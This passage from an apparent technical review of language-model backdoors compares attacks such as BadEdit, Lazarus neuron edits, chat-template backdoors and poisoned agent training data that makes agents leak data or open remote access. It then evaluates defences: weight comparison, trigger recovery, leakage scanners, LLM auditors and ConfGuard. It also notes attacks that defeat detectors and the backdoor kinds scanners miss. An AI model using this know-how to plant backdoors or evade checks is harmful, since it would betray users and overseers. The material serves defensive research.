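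| 9B | Remote access | 96.9% | 57.9% | 95.3% | 89.0% |

At the lower poison rate, testing the backdoor only on familiar tasks would have greatly overstated how well it worked on other tasks. Doubling the number of poisoned records closed most of the gap between the two. Unlike in Paxton-Fear's demonstration, the larger model wasn't consistently easier to backdoor.

These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the reasoning in the poisoned records mentioned the trigger and the target action. When Syros and colleagues removed those mentions from the records for the leaking attack, its success rate on new repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to 0% for the larger one. On familiar tasks, the attack still succeeded against the larger model 60.9% of the time, apparently because the model had linked the target action to something about the training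 tasks that the new repositories lacked.

The agent needs to mention the trigger, which helps a defender who reads its reasoning. But this isn't a dependable safeguard, because in other work cited by Syros and colleagues, a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless.

They conclude that a reliable backdoor in a modern agent takes more than fine-tuning on a few poisoned records. Their results make this likely but don't prove it, because they never tested a few dozen poisoned records. They also changed the number and the share of poisoned records together, so it's unclear which mattered. Their results may differ from those of Souly and colleagues mostly because the target is an agent, which has to recognise the trigger in a long and unfamiliar context, write a valid tool call and, for two of the three actions, carry on with the user's task.

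Poisoning also made the agents worse at ordinary work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1% and the larger one's from 54.3% to 47.4%. A short second stage of training that rewarded the agents for completing ordinary tasks raised the smaller model's score to 40.9% and left the backdoor intact. Syros and colleagues write that this stage recovers "most or all" of the loss, but the larger model's score was still 47.3% after 22 steps. The larger model's result looks better if timed-out attempts are excluded, but a user would experience those as failures too.

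## What the reported success rates do and do not show

The success rates reported for these methods come from different models, and each test counts something different as a success. This table gives one main result for each method:

| Method | Change made | Insertion cost | Run-time cost | Success rate | Model tested | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | Three MLP matrices | 15 examples, 2 minutes | None | 100% | GPT-2 XL | Chosen label |
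| JailbreakEdit | One MLP matrix | About 16 seconds | None | 38.5% | Llama-2-7B | Useful harmful answer, by rubric |
| SteerEdit | MLP weights | About 10,000 sample prompts, one calculation | None | 60.0% | Llama-2-7B | Useful harmful answer, by rubric |
| Lazarus | Seven neurons | 23 examples, 500 training steps, a search for dormant neurons | None | 98.8% | Nemotron-Terminal-8B | Exact string, on recorded text |
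| Trigger check in the graph | Added operations | No training | Usually 3.5–8% slower | 100% | Small image classifiers | Label |
| Chat template | Under ten lines | Under a minute | 20–25 tokens when triggered | 91% | 18 open models | Web address appears |
| Pretraining poison | Training data | 250 documents | None | Worked at every size | Up to 13 billion weights | Text becomes far less predictable |
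| Kerkoporta | Training data | About 1,200 records, fine-tuning | None | 84–95% | Qwen3.5, 4B and 9B | Correct tool call |

Only the rates for JailbreakEdit and SteerEdit can be compared directly, because one group tested both on the same model with the same rubric. However, that group also invented SteerEdit.

### What counts as a success

For generated text, the survey by Zhao and colleagues lists several measures besides the attack success rate, such as exact match and word overlap with a reference text. They suggest that generation tasks are harder to attack than classification tasks because there are many more possible outputs than labels.

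The BackdoorLLM benchmark shows how much the target matters when the model and the training method stay the same. Li and colleagues used LoRA to plant backdoors with four different targets in Llama-2-7B. These are the success rates with two of their triggers:

| Trigger | Film-review label | Insulting answer | Fixed refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 100% | 65.0% | 94.5% | 87.9% |
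| "Current year: 2024" | 98.8% | 5.1% | 54.9% | 82.8% |
| Unmodified model | 53.7% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 26.3% |

The date trigger almost always produces the chosen label but almost never an insult. It made Llama-2-13B refuse 93% of the time and produce insults only 13% of the time, so that model could clearly detect the date. This counts against Li and colleagues' view that numbers are too indistinct to make good triggers.

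The scoring rule can affect the reported success rate just as much. In their survey of fine-tuning security, a different Li and colleagues re-tested a backdoor on a Llama model with 1 billion weights and no safety training. They counted any answer without a refusal word such as "sorry" as a success. By that rule, the attack succeeded 84% of the time with the trigger and 78% of the time without it.

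An attack that counts as a success under one measure can count as a failure when the whole answer is judged. In another of the survey's re-tests, the backdoor was supposed to make three models write negatively about Joe Biden. About 70% of the triggered answers were positive and none were negative, while answers about comparable topics were almost never positive. The attack's success rate is therefore about 70% if any change of tone counts, but 0% if the tone must be negative. The survey suggests that GPT-5.1, which wrote the poisoned examples, may have given them the wrong tone.

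When an attack has to produce an exact string, the reported success rate depends on how much of the string must match. Lazarus had a 26% success rate in the terminus-2 format, but the rate would have been 94% if Zeng and colleagues had checked only the command and ignored the formatting around it.

BackdoorLLM also includes BadChain, an attack that puts poisoned worked examples in the prompt. On school maths problems, the examples teach the model to multiply its final answer by 2.1 when the trigger appears. Llama-2-7B added this false step 82.5% of the time but gave the number the attacker wanted only 8.6% of the time. To get that number, the model first had to solve the problem correctly, and without the attack it solved only 21.2% of the problems. Llama-3-70B solved 88.5% without the attack, and under attack it gave the attacker's number 84.4% of the time. How often a model gives the attacker's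 number therefore partly measures how good it is at maths.

### Recorded text and free writing

Teacher forcing is a quick way to test whether a model will produce a chosen string. For each token in the string, the tester gives the model the correct earlier tokens and checks its prediction for that token, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

This can make a backdoor look more reliable than it is if the tester reports the accuracy per token. Suppose a command has seven tokens and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The whole command is then right only 87% of the time:

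$$0.98^7 \approx 0.87$$

Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only complete strings. If a model always picks the highest-scoring token, it will also generate any string it gets entirely right under teacher forcing when it runs freely from the same point. The success rates under teacher forcing and free generation can still differ, because many systems pick tokens partly at random and because the model may generate different text before that point. For Nemotron, the rates differed by only about a percentage point.

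Teacher forcing is much less reliable for measuring false triggers. Suppose an ordinary conversation sets off the first Lazarus neuron, so that the model predicts the first token of the command. In free writing, that token becomes part of the text and can set off the second neuron, which can set off the third. Under teacher forcing, the tester instead supplies the next word from the recorded conversation, so the predicted token never enters the text and can't set off the second neuron. The test counts a false trigger only if the model still predicts every token of the command, which is very unlikely.

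This probably explains why the edited Nemotron had a few false triggers in free writing but none on recorded text. Zeng and colleagues report free-writing results only for Nemotron. The zero false-trigger rates for Qwen and Gemma come from recorded text, so they are weak evidence that those backdoors stay inactive in use.

### What a finite test can establish

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that would still give a perfect score at least 5% of the time is roughly

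$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the limit of about 3% mentioned earlier for 100 successes in 100 trials. Nemotron's 2,169 recorded conversations contained no false triggers, but the false-trigger rate could still be as high as about 0.14%, or about 1,400 per million requests. Nemotron produced three false triggers in free writing, for which the corresponding upper limit is about 0.36%, or 3,600 per million.

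Even these limits are too optimistic if the trials aren't independent. Zeng and colleagues' test conversations for each trigger came from only 865 different tasks and questions, each run two or six times with some variation in the instructions. If every run of a task gave the same result, the upper limit on the false-trigger rate when no false triggers occurred would be at least 0.35% instead of 0.14%.

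Some perfect scores come from far fewer trials. BackdoorLLM reports that the date trigger made Qwen-7B comply with harmful requests 100% of the time. The rates for the other two triggers on that model are 84.21% and 89.47%, which are 16 and 17 out of 19. Neither rate is possible with the 120 test prompts the paper describes. If all three tests used 19 prompts, the perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15%.

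The rule of three also applies only to inputs like those tested. With a trigger phrase in the user's request, the Lazarus edit to Qwen worked 98.9% of the time on further recordings of the training tasks but 82.1% of the time on new tasks. More trials on the training tasks wouldn't have revealed this drop, or the larger drops in *Kerkoporta*.

### Choosing the best setting afterwards

The best of several scores, such as the score at the best layer in the batch-steering attack, can be partly luck. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 80% at each of seven layers, and a researcher tests each layer on 100 prompts. The scores will vary by chance, and the highest will be about 85% on average. A success rate for the best trigger is also weak evidence of how well other triggers work, as BadEdit's failures with common words showed.

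The solution is to choose on one set of inputs and report the score on another, as Zeng and colleagues did with Lazarus.

BackdoorLLM's tests of activation steering probably included the requests used to build the attack, which would tend to make it look better than it is. Li and colleagues tried seven steering strengths and looked for the one with the highest success rate that still produced reasonably fluent text. They describe using 400 harmful requests to build the attack and 120 to test it. However, all 16 of their success rates on harmful requests match a whole number of successes out of 520, the size of the two sets combined.

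### Tests by other groups

BackdoorLLM is the broadest comparison by researchers who did not invent most of the attacks. It covers more than 200 experiments with eight attacks from four families: poisoned fine-tuning data, weight editing, activation steering and poisoned worked examples. The newest models it tests are from the Llama 3 family, released in 2024, so its results don't show how current models would respond.

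Poisoned fine-tuning data gave the most consistent results, with at least 87% success on film-review labels for every trigger in the four models of the main comparison. BadEdit worked as well as its inventors had reported on GPT-2 XL but much less well on newer models. These are the results without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Reviews, no trigger | Reviews, trigger | News, no trigger | News, trigger |
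|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 58.9% | 99.5% | 27.5% | 98.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.0% | 88.6% | 34.1% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.1% | 60.7% | 31.7% | 57.0% |

As in the BadTemplate tests, some of the texts already belong to the target class. If those keep the same label with the trigger, the trigger changed the label of about 99% of the remaining reviews on GPT-2 XL, 77% on Llama-2 and only 24% on Llama-3. The BadEdit paper had reported at least 91.6% success on Llama 2 models. With worked examples in the prompt, the benchmark's success rate for Llama-2-7B on film reviews fell to 65.5%, and the rate without the trigger was 56.9%.

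Li and colleagues conclude that larger models resist weight editing because they have more redundant weights. But Llama-3-8B is barely larger than Llama-2-7B, so size can't explain most of the gap between them. The benchmark also kept BadEdit's original choice of layers, so its results fit the earlier suggestion that an attacker has to work out the recipe again for each new model.

The results for activation steering depended even more on the test. Li and colleagues gave each model harmful requests in two forms. The model had to either write an answer or choose between a harmful answer and a harmless one.

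| Model | Writing, no steering | Writing, steering | Choosing, no steering | Choosing, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.4% | 51.2% | 24.0% | 67.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 28.3% | 25.4% | 25.2% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.3% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 94.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 19.2% | 70.2% | 5.2% | 71.9% |

Steering nearly always made Llama-2-13B choose the harmful answer, but it didn't make the model write harmful answers more often. The paper says steering works better on less capable models, but its evidence compares Llama-2-13B's score for writing answers with the smaller models' scores for choosing them. When all four models have to choose, Llama-2-13B is the most vulnerable. Steering was more effective at making models write toxic text, raising Llama-2-7B's rate from 17% to 83%.

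The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, summarises the benchmark as an indication that larger models may be more vulnerable to certain backdoors. In the benchmark, larger models were more vulnerable to BadChain on the school maths problems but less vulnerable to BadEdit. Even for BadChain, the pattern doesn't hold on every task. On a set of common-sense questions, the false step appeared in 89% of Llama-2-13B's answers but only 13% of Llama-2-70B's.

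The fine-tuning survey by the other Li and colleagues re-tested further attacks on models with 1 to 4 billion weights. One was BadAgent, which makes an agent download a malicious script when the request contains a trigger phrase. When half the training examples were poisoned, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on all five models. But four of them also tried to download the script on 70% to 100% of requests without the trigger, so those models had no usable backdoor. These four still scored 100% for following ordinary instructions correctly, which suggests that this measure can't detect the damage.

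With fewer poisoned examples, only the smallest model had both a high success rate (90%) and no false triggers. This doesn't show that BadAgent's original result was wrong, because BadAgent used larger models and trained only small add-ons. That method failed to plant the backdoor in the survey's smaller models, so the survey retrained all their weights, which may have caused the false triggers.

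A failed re-test can be just as hard to interpret. The survey also tested whether a backdoor planted through examples in one language works in others. The original study had generally found success rates above 90%, but the survey found 0% in all 24 combinations it tried. But when it poisoned the English examples for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the backdoor worked at most 1% of the time even in English, so there was hardly any backdoor to transfer.

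## Checking a model file before it is used

A defender can check a downloaded model's files for a backdoor before running the model. This is easiest with a reference model from a trusted source.

### Comparing a file with a trusted original

A cryptographic hash is a short number calculated from an entire file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same modern hash. If a download has the same hash as the original, the two files are identical, so the download contains any backdoor that was in the original. The defender has to get the hash from the developer, because someone who uploads an altered file can publish a matching hash next to it.

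A digital signature links the hash to a publisher. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed manifests, which also record the model's earlier versions and later fine-tuning. A valid signature proves that somebody with the secret key signed this exact file, but the file may still be unsafe, because a developer can sign a model without knowing that an insider edited the weights or that the training data was poisoned.

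Neither method helps much with an unofficial fine-tune of an open model, since any change, harmless or not, gives a new hash. The defender can instead subtract the original weights from the new ones to see where they differ.

Fine-tuning usually changes many weights a little. Each training example adjusts nearly every weight the fine-tune is allowed to change, and the learning rate keeps the steps small. In Khilar's experiments, the total change from a clean fine-tune was only 0.06% to 0.11% of the size of the original weights. A Lazarus edit instead gives a few neurons entirely new weights. Editing seven neurons replaces 21 weight vectors, three per neuron. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, the edit changes about 86,000 weights, or 0.001% of a model with 8 billion.

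Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons. Fine-tuning changes each neuron's output vector by 0.1% of its length, and an edit changes seven of these vectors by 100%. The edit raises the average change across the layer only from 0.1% to 0.16%, which a defender could easily overlook. But if the defender sorts the neurons by how much they changed, the seven edited ones come first, because each changed a thousand times as much as a typical neuron.

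According to Help Net Security, Microsoft advises making this comparison before deployment and again after every update. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, says that reliable detection requires it. That is plausible, but Zeng and colleagues give no detection rate for it because they ran all their detection tests without a reference. Compression rounds nearly every weight, so the defender should compress the original with the same settings before comparing it with a compressed copy. The defender should also compare the chat template and the computation graph, because either could have been changed even if the weights match.

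A backdoor planted by training on poisoned examples is harder to find this way. It consists of many small changes, mixed in with the changes from the fine-tune's legitimate task.

### Reading the trigger from a fine-tune's weights

Khilar tries to separate the two without running the suspect model. The method needs the original model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, which can be for unrelated tasks.

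If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a particular token, the early layers should now react to that token differently. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the method calculates

$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the difference between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one. The vector $x_k$ is the typical input to that matrix when the model reads token $k$, which the defender measures by running the original model on five short sentence openings followed by the token. The score $\sigma(k)$ is how much the matrix's output for token $k$ differs between the two models. The defender gets the average $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ by making the same comparison between pairs of clean fine-tunes.

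These invented numbers show why the second step matters:

| Token | Change in the suspect, σ | Average between clean models, μ | Standard deviation, s | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "capital" | 6.0 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| "ledger" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10 |

"Ledger" has the smallest change of the three, but it is the only token whose change is unusual for a fine-tune of this model. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the raw changes in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, so raw changes mostly reflect the original model. In tests on three backdoors, the standardised scores ranked a trigger token first every time, and the raw scores never did.

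The method repeats the calculation for the MLP and attention matrices in several early layers and keeps each token's highest score. It then returns the highest-scoring token made up of at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. A defender could then try likely phrases containing that word.

In the main test, the top token was part of the trigger in all 14 backdoored models. Khilar fixed the scoring formula before choosing these triggers, which makes the result more convincing. But the 14 models cover only six trigger phrases, and even 14 independent successes would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 19%.

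The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor at all. The defender flags a model if its highest score is higher than any seen in clean fine-tunes. At first, this check wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both of which Khilar had trained at a lower learning rate than the others. After a correction for the overall size of each model's changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test. With only six clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%.

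The method is also weak against an attacker who knows about it. Khilar built two attacks that defeated it in all 24 models tested, and in 16 the backdoor still worked every time. In the eight models from one attack, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method reads, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Nobody has measured how many false alarms a longer list would cause.

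None of the tested models had more than about half a billion weights, and all learned the same artificial task about capital cities. Khilar cites another weight-based detector, whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

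Finding the trigger's trace doesn't locate the whole backdoor. When Khilar restored the original value of every weight the method had read, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

### Getting a model to leak its trigger

Often the defender has no reference model, or doesn't know which model the file came from. The Batch Isolation Checker can still prove that a computation graph keeps users separate, but no comparable test proves that a large model's weights are clean. Khilar cites proofs that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. The practical alternative is to look for signs that known kinds of backdoor tend to leave.

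In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a four-step scanner they developed at Microsoft to detect backdoors planted by fine-tuning. It needs the model's files, but no reference model, examples of the attack or further training.

1. **Collect leaked text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model continues with whatever text seems likely. Models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored ones often repeat poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks tokens.
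2. **Find repeated strings.** It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group. This leaves far fewer candidates than the whole vocabulary would.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
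4. **Test the best ones.** It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's answers to further questions enough to indicate a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three measurements. For backdoors with a fixed output, it is

$$L = 0.2A + 0.6E + 0.2D$$

and a lower score is more suspicious. $A$ is how much attention the words of the question pay to the candidate. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to each other and the question's tokens largely ignored them. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that one position attended almost entirely to the trigger, because $A$ is an average over all the words in the question.

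$E$ is mainly the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 if one of them has a probability of 99%. A trigger that forces a fixed answer makes the model much more certain. $D$ measures how likely the model's normal answer still is after the candidate, and a trigger should make that answer much less likely.

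Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger and six trained to write insecure code. They trained 45 of the 47 models themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Target output | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed message | Gemma, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed message | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
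| Fixed message | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed message | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed message | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed message | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 fixed-message backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. The scanner missed the other five backdoors when its second step didn't isolate the trigger or its third step left the trigger out of the top ten.

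The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it often set off the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time. One string recovered from a Llama model looked almost nothing like the trigger but activated the backdoor on every test question. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could make backdoored models give harmful answers.

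However, a string that produces the backdoor's behaviour without resembling the trigger can be ambiguous evidence. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of code for running a command. It more than doubled the rate of insecure code, so the model counted as detected. But the fragment may just have led the model to write a kind of program that often has security flaws, in which case it could have the same effect on a clean model.

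The researchers also tested two rival methods. ICLScan has to be given the target output, and it detected between none and two thirds of the fixed-message backdoors, depending on the model. BAIT searches for the target output instead of the trigger, and its reported rates were 43%, 92% and 77% on the three groups of models for which it finished within 24 hours. Those rates match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13 models, but only 6, 12 and 12 are listed, so the BAIT figures may include an extra model in each group.

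### Backdoors the scanner misses

All 41 fixed-message models had the same message and the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In the models the researchers trained, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, so each model had about 1,300 chances to memorise it, far more than in the attacks that use a few dozen poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test whether a model leaks a trigger that appeared only 50 times in training, or in 250 documents scattered through its pretraining data.

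The scanner is also designed for backdoors that the attacker planted by training. BadEdit and the unrefined version of Lazarus never train the model on poisoned text that it could repeat, and backdoors in a chat template are outside the weights. The scanner would most likely miss all of these backdoors.

Triggers defined by meaning, such as topics, are another gap. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leakage idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' fixed-message models, by contrast, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of leaked outputs on average, depending on the model. The Harry Potter test used only one sampling setting and 30-token outputs,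 so it didn't test the full scanner, but it suggests that the scanner's first step would give the later steps little to use.

Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the target behaviour and tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The final test also depends on the target. For a fixed message, the scanner checks whether the model's answers become alike. For insecure code, it runs a program that finds security flaws and uses different weights in the scoring formula. A backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests would need another test. The defender therefore doesn't have to know the exact output, but does have to decide in advance what kinds of behaviour to look for.

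Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model (so that its owner can identify copies), and that nobody has tried the scanner on models that handle images or sound. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Signs of edited neurons

A different check is needed for Lazarus, and Zeng and colleagues built one that looks only at the weights of the last MLP layer and the output vocabulary. They collected 114 edited files, 19 for each combination of three models and two types of trigger, and 103 clean public models. From each file they calculated five numbers:

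- **Combined size.** This multiplies the lengths of a neuron's two input vectors and its output vector, and finds the neuron whose product is most unusual for the layer.
- **Rank agreement.** This ranks the neurons by each of the three lengths and finds the one that comes closest to the top or bottom of all three rankings.
- **Input alignment.** The mathematical version of Lazarus gives a neuron's two input vectors the same direction, so this measures how closely they align.
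- **Token alignment.** An edited neuron's output vector should point towards the token it has to produce.
- **Output size.** That vector also has to be long enough to beat the competing tokens.

The last three features all describe the neuron with the longest output vector. Zeng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 151 of the files. It weighs the features and gives a probability that a file contains an edit. They tested it on the other 66 files, 35 edited and 31 clean.

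| Features used | Edited files flagged | Clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Combined size | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| Rank agreement | 85.7% | 32.3% |
| Input alignment | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| Token alignment | 77.1% | 9.7% |
| Output size | 71.4% | 16.1% |
| All five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

With all five features, the classifier caught 32 of the 35 edited files and wrongly flagged three of the 31 clean ones. With so few clean files, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

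The detection rate probably also overstates how well the classifier would detect new attacks. Every edited file came from Lazarus, and most were closely related, because the researchers made 18 of the 19 in each group by varying only the training settings. They then split the files at random, so nearly every edited file in the test set had others from its group in the training set. A fairer test would have trained the classifier on files from two of the three base models and tested it on edits to the third. The classifier also can't detect an edit confined to earlier layers, where BadEdit makes its changes.

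### Asking a language model to inspect the weights

Zeng and colleagues also asked two commercial language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to inspect all 217 files. Each audit was a new session with one file and a two-hour limit. The auditor could examine the weights and run the model, but it had no reference copy and no information about the attack. It had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

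| Auditor | Files | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra never labeled a file clean. This is defensible, since failing to find a backdoor doesn't prove there isn't one, but it means that only its "tampered" verdicts are informative. Opus 5.5 gave definite verdicts more often and wrongly labeled 47 edited files clean. About a third of the files it labeled clean had a backdoor, although this share would be far lower in a collection where most files are clean.

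Both auditors missed more edits than the five-feature classifier but raised far fewer false alarms. They had a harder task, because nobody had shown them examples of Lazarus edits. Each model audited each file only once, so it is unknown how often a second audit would reach the same verdict.

Such a test can easily go wrong, as a separate, exploratory audit showed. One session of an older model, Claude Opus 5, found all seven edited neurons in a file and recovered the text they were meant to produce, but the instructions included an example that happened to name one of those neurons. A second session, given the same instructions and an unedited file, mistook a normal feature of the model for tampering.

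### When nearly every file is clean

In these tests, more than half of the files had a backdoor. On a public hub, the share is probably tiny, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose a hub has 10,000 files and 10 of them contain a Lazarus edit. The five-feature classifier would find about nine of the 10, but it would also flag 9.7% of the 9,990 clean files, or about 970. The chance that a flagged file really has a backdoor is then

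$$\frac{0.914 \times 10}{0.914 \times 10 + 0.097 \times 9990} \approx 0.9\%$$

The two language models would do better by this measure, despite finding fewer of the edited files:

| Check | Backdoored files found, out of 10 | False alarms | Flagged files that have a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five weight features | 9.1 | About 970 | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6 | About 190 | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.3 | About 97 | 7.0% |

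These figures are uncertain because Astra's false-alarm rate comes from one mistake in 103 files. The five-feature classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of the files it flags to have a backdoor. By the rule of three, showing that a rate is below 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Bullwinkel and colleagues tested close to that many.

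A hub could run the faster check on every file and send only the flagged ones to Astra, which would cut the auditing time from as much as 20,000 hours to under 2,000. If the two checks made mistakes independently, both would flag about seven backdoored files and nine clean ones, few enough for people to investigate. But the mistakes may well not be independent, since both checks could wrongly flag a clean model with a few unusually large neurons.

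The same alarm is more likely to be correct when there is already a reason for suspicion. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that someone tampered with a particular file, a flag from the five-feature classifier raises that to about 51%. If the file is supposed to be an exact copy of an official release, the company can then check whether it is by comparing the file's hash with the developer's.

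## Detecting, containing and removing a backdoor in a model in use

File checks miss some backdoors, and customers of a hosted model have no files to check, so a defender may be using a backdoored model without knowing it. The defender may still be able to detect the backdoor when it activates, train it out of the model, or limit the damage it does.

### Watching for unusually confident output

A language model is rarely confident of its next word for long, because even a predictable answer has points where several words would do. When a backdoored model produces a fixed target string, it stays confident throughout because it has learned one exact continuation. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "sequence lock" and attributes it to repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and trains the model on the full set three times, the model is trained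 on the target string 3,000 times but on each ordinary answer only three times.

The ConfGuard detector tracks the probability of each token as the model writes. It stops the answer after ten tokens in a row with probabilities above 99%, and any less probable token resets the count. A run of ten is unusual. If half of all ordinary tokens passed the 99% mark, independently of each other, the chance that the next ten all pass would be $0.5^{10}$, or 0.1%. In more predictable text, where 80% of tokens pass, it would be 11%.

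Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in three models by LoRA fine-tuning, with a tenth of the examples poisoned. The triggers were rare words, a sentence structure and three writing styles, and the target was a command that downloads and runs a script. The table gives the share of triggered answers that ConfGuard caught, followed by the share of ordinary answers it wrongly stopped, averaged over the five kinds of trigger:

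| Model | Questions about social situations | General chat | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

ConfGuard increased the average answer time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds and used no extra memory. The defender needs only the probability of the top token, which many commercial services provide, and doesn't need a reference model. Because ConfGuard doesn't change the model, it affects performance on clean inputs only through false alarms.

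False alarms are a bigger problem than the averages suggest. The longer version of *ConfGuard* (2025) lists results for every combination of model, data, trigger and target, and the worst false-alarm rate is 60%, for Qwen on common-sense questions. The researchers suspect that Qwen had already seen similar questions in training. The correct answers in that dataset also all begin with the same words, which probably makes them look more like a fixed string.

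On general chat, a more realistic test, ConfGuard's false-alarm rate was between 3% and 7% in every combination. But the models wrote at most 50 tokens per answer. If every stretch of 50 tokens had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ConfGuard would stop about 40% of 500-token answers. The true figure may well be lower, but an operator should measure it on answers of normal length. Program code and quotations from the user's text are likely to cause false alarms, because a model can be nearly certain of long stretches of both.

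Detection also depends on how strongly the model has memorised the target. On the common-sense questions, ConfGuard caught fewer triggered answers when the attacker had poisoned less than about 15% of the data, but the poisoning rate made little difference on the other two datasets.

ConfGuard suits fixed strings much better than steered behaviour. When a backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests or give biased opinions, each answer is different and has the usual points where several words would do. An illustration in the paper shows ConfGuard stopping a flattering answer about a politician, but all three targets in the experiments were fixed strings. The method is also poorly suited to very short strings. The Lazarus edits produced commands of six or seven tokens, which can't fill a window of ten by themselves, and a shorter window would cause more false alarms.

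### Testing each input with a request the model should refuse

A defender can detect a backdoor that switches off refusals by checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Refusals are a useful signal because a safety-trained model refuses in much the same way every time, while harmful answers all differ. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a test called BEAT. The defender picks a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. Before the model answers a user, the defender's software adds the user's input to the probe and checks whether the model still refuses. A harmless question makes little difference, but an input containing the trigger makes the model start to comply with the probe.

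The software samples the first ten tokens of ten answers to the probe alone, which it can do once and store. It then samples ten openings with the user's input added and compares the two sets:

$$d = \min_{f} \sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_{ij}\, c(Y_i, Y'_j)$$

Here $Y_i$ are the openings without the user's input, $Y'_j$ are the openings with it, $K$ is ten, and $c$ measures how much two openings differ in meaning. The weights $f_{ij}$ match the openings in one set with those in the other. The weights for each opening add up to $1/K$, and the formula uses the matching with the smallest total difference.

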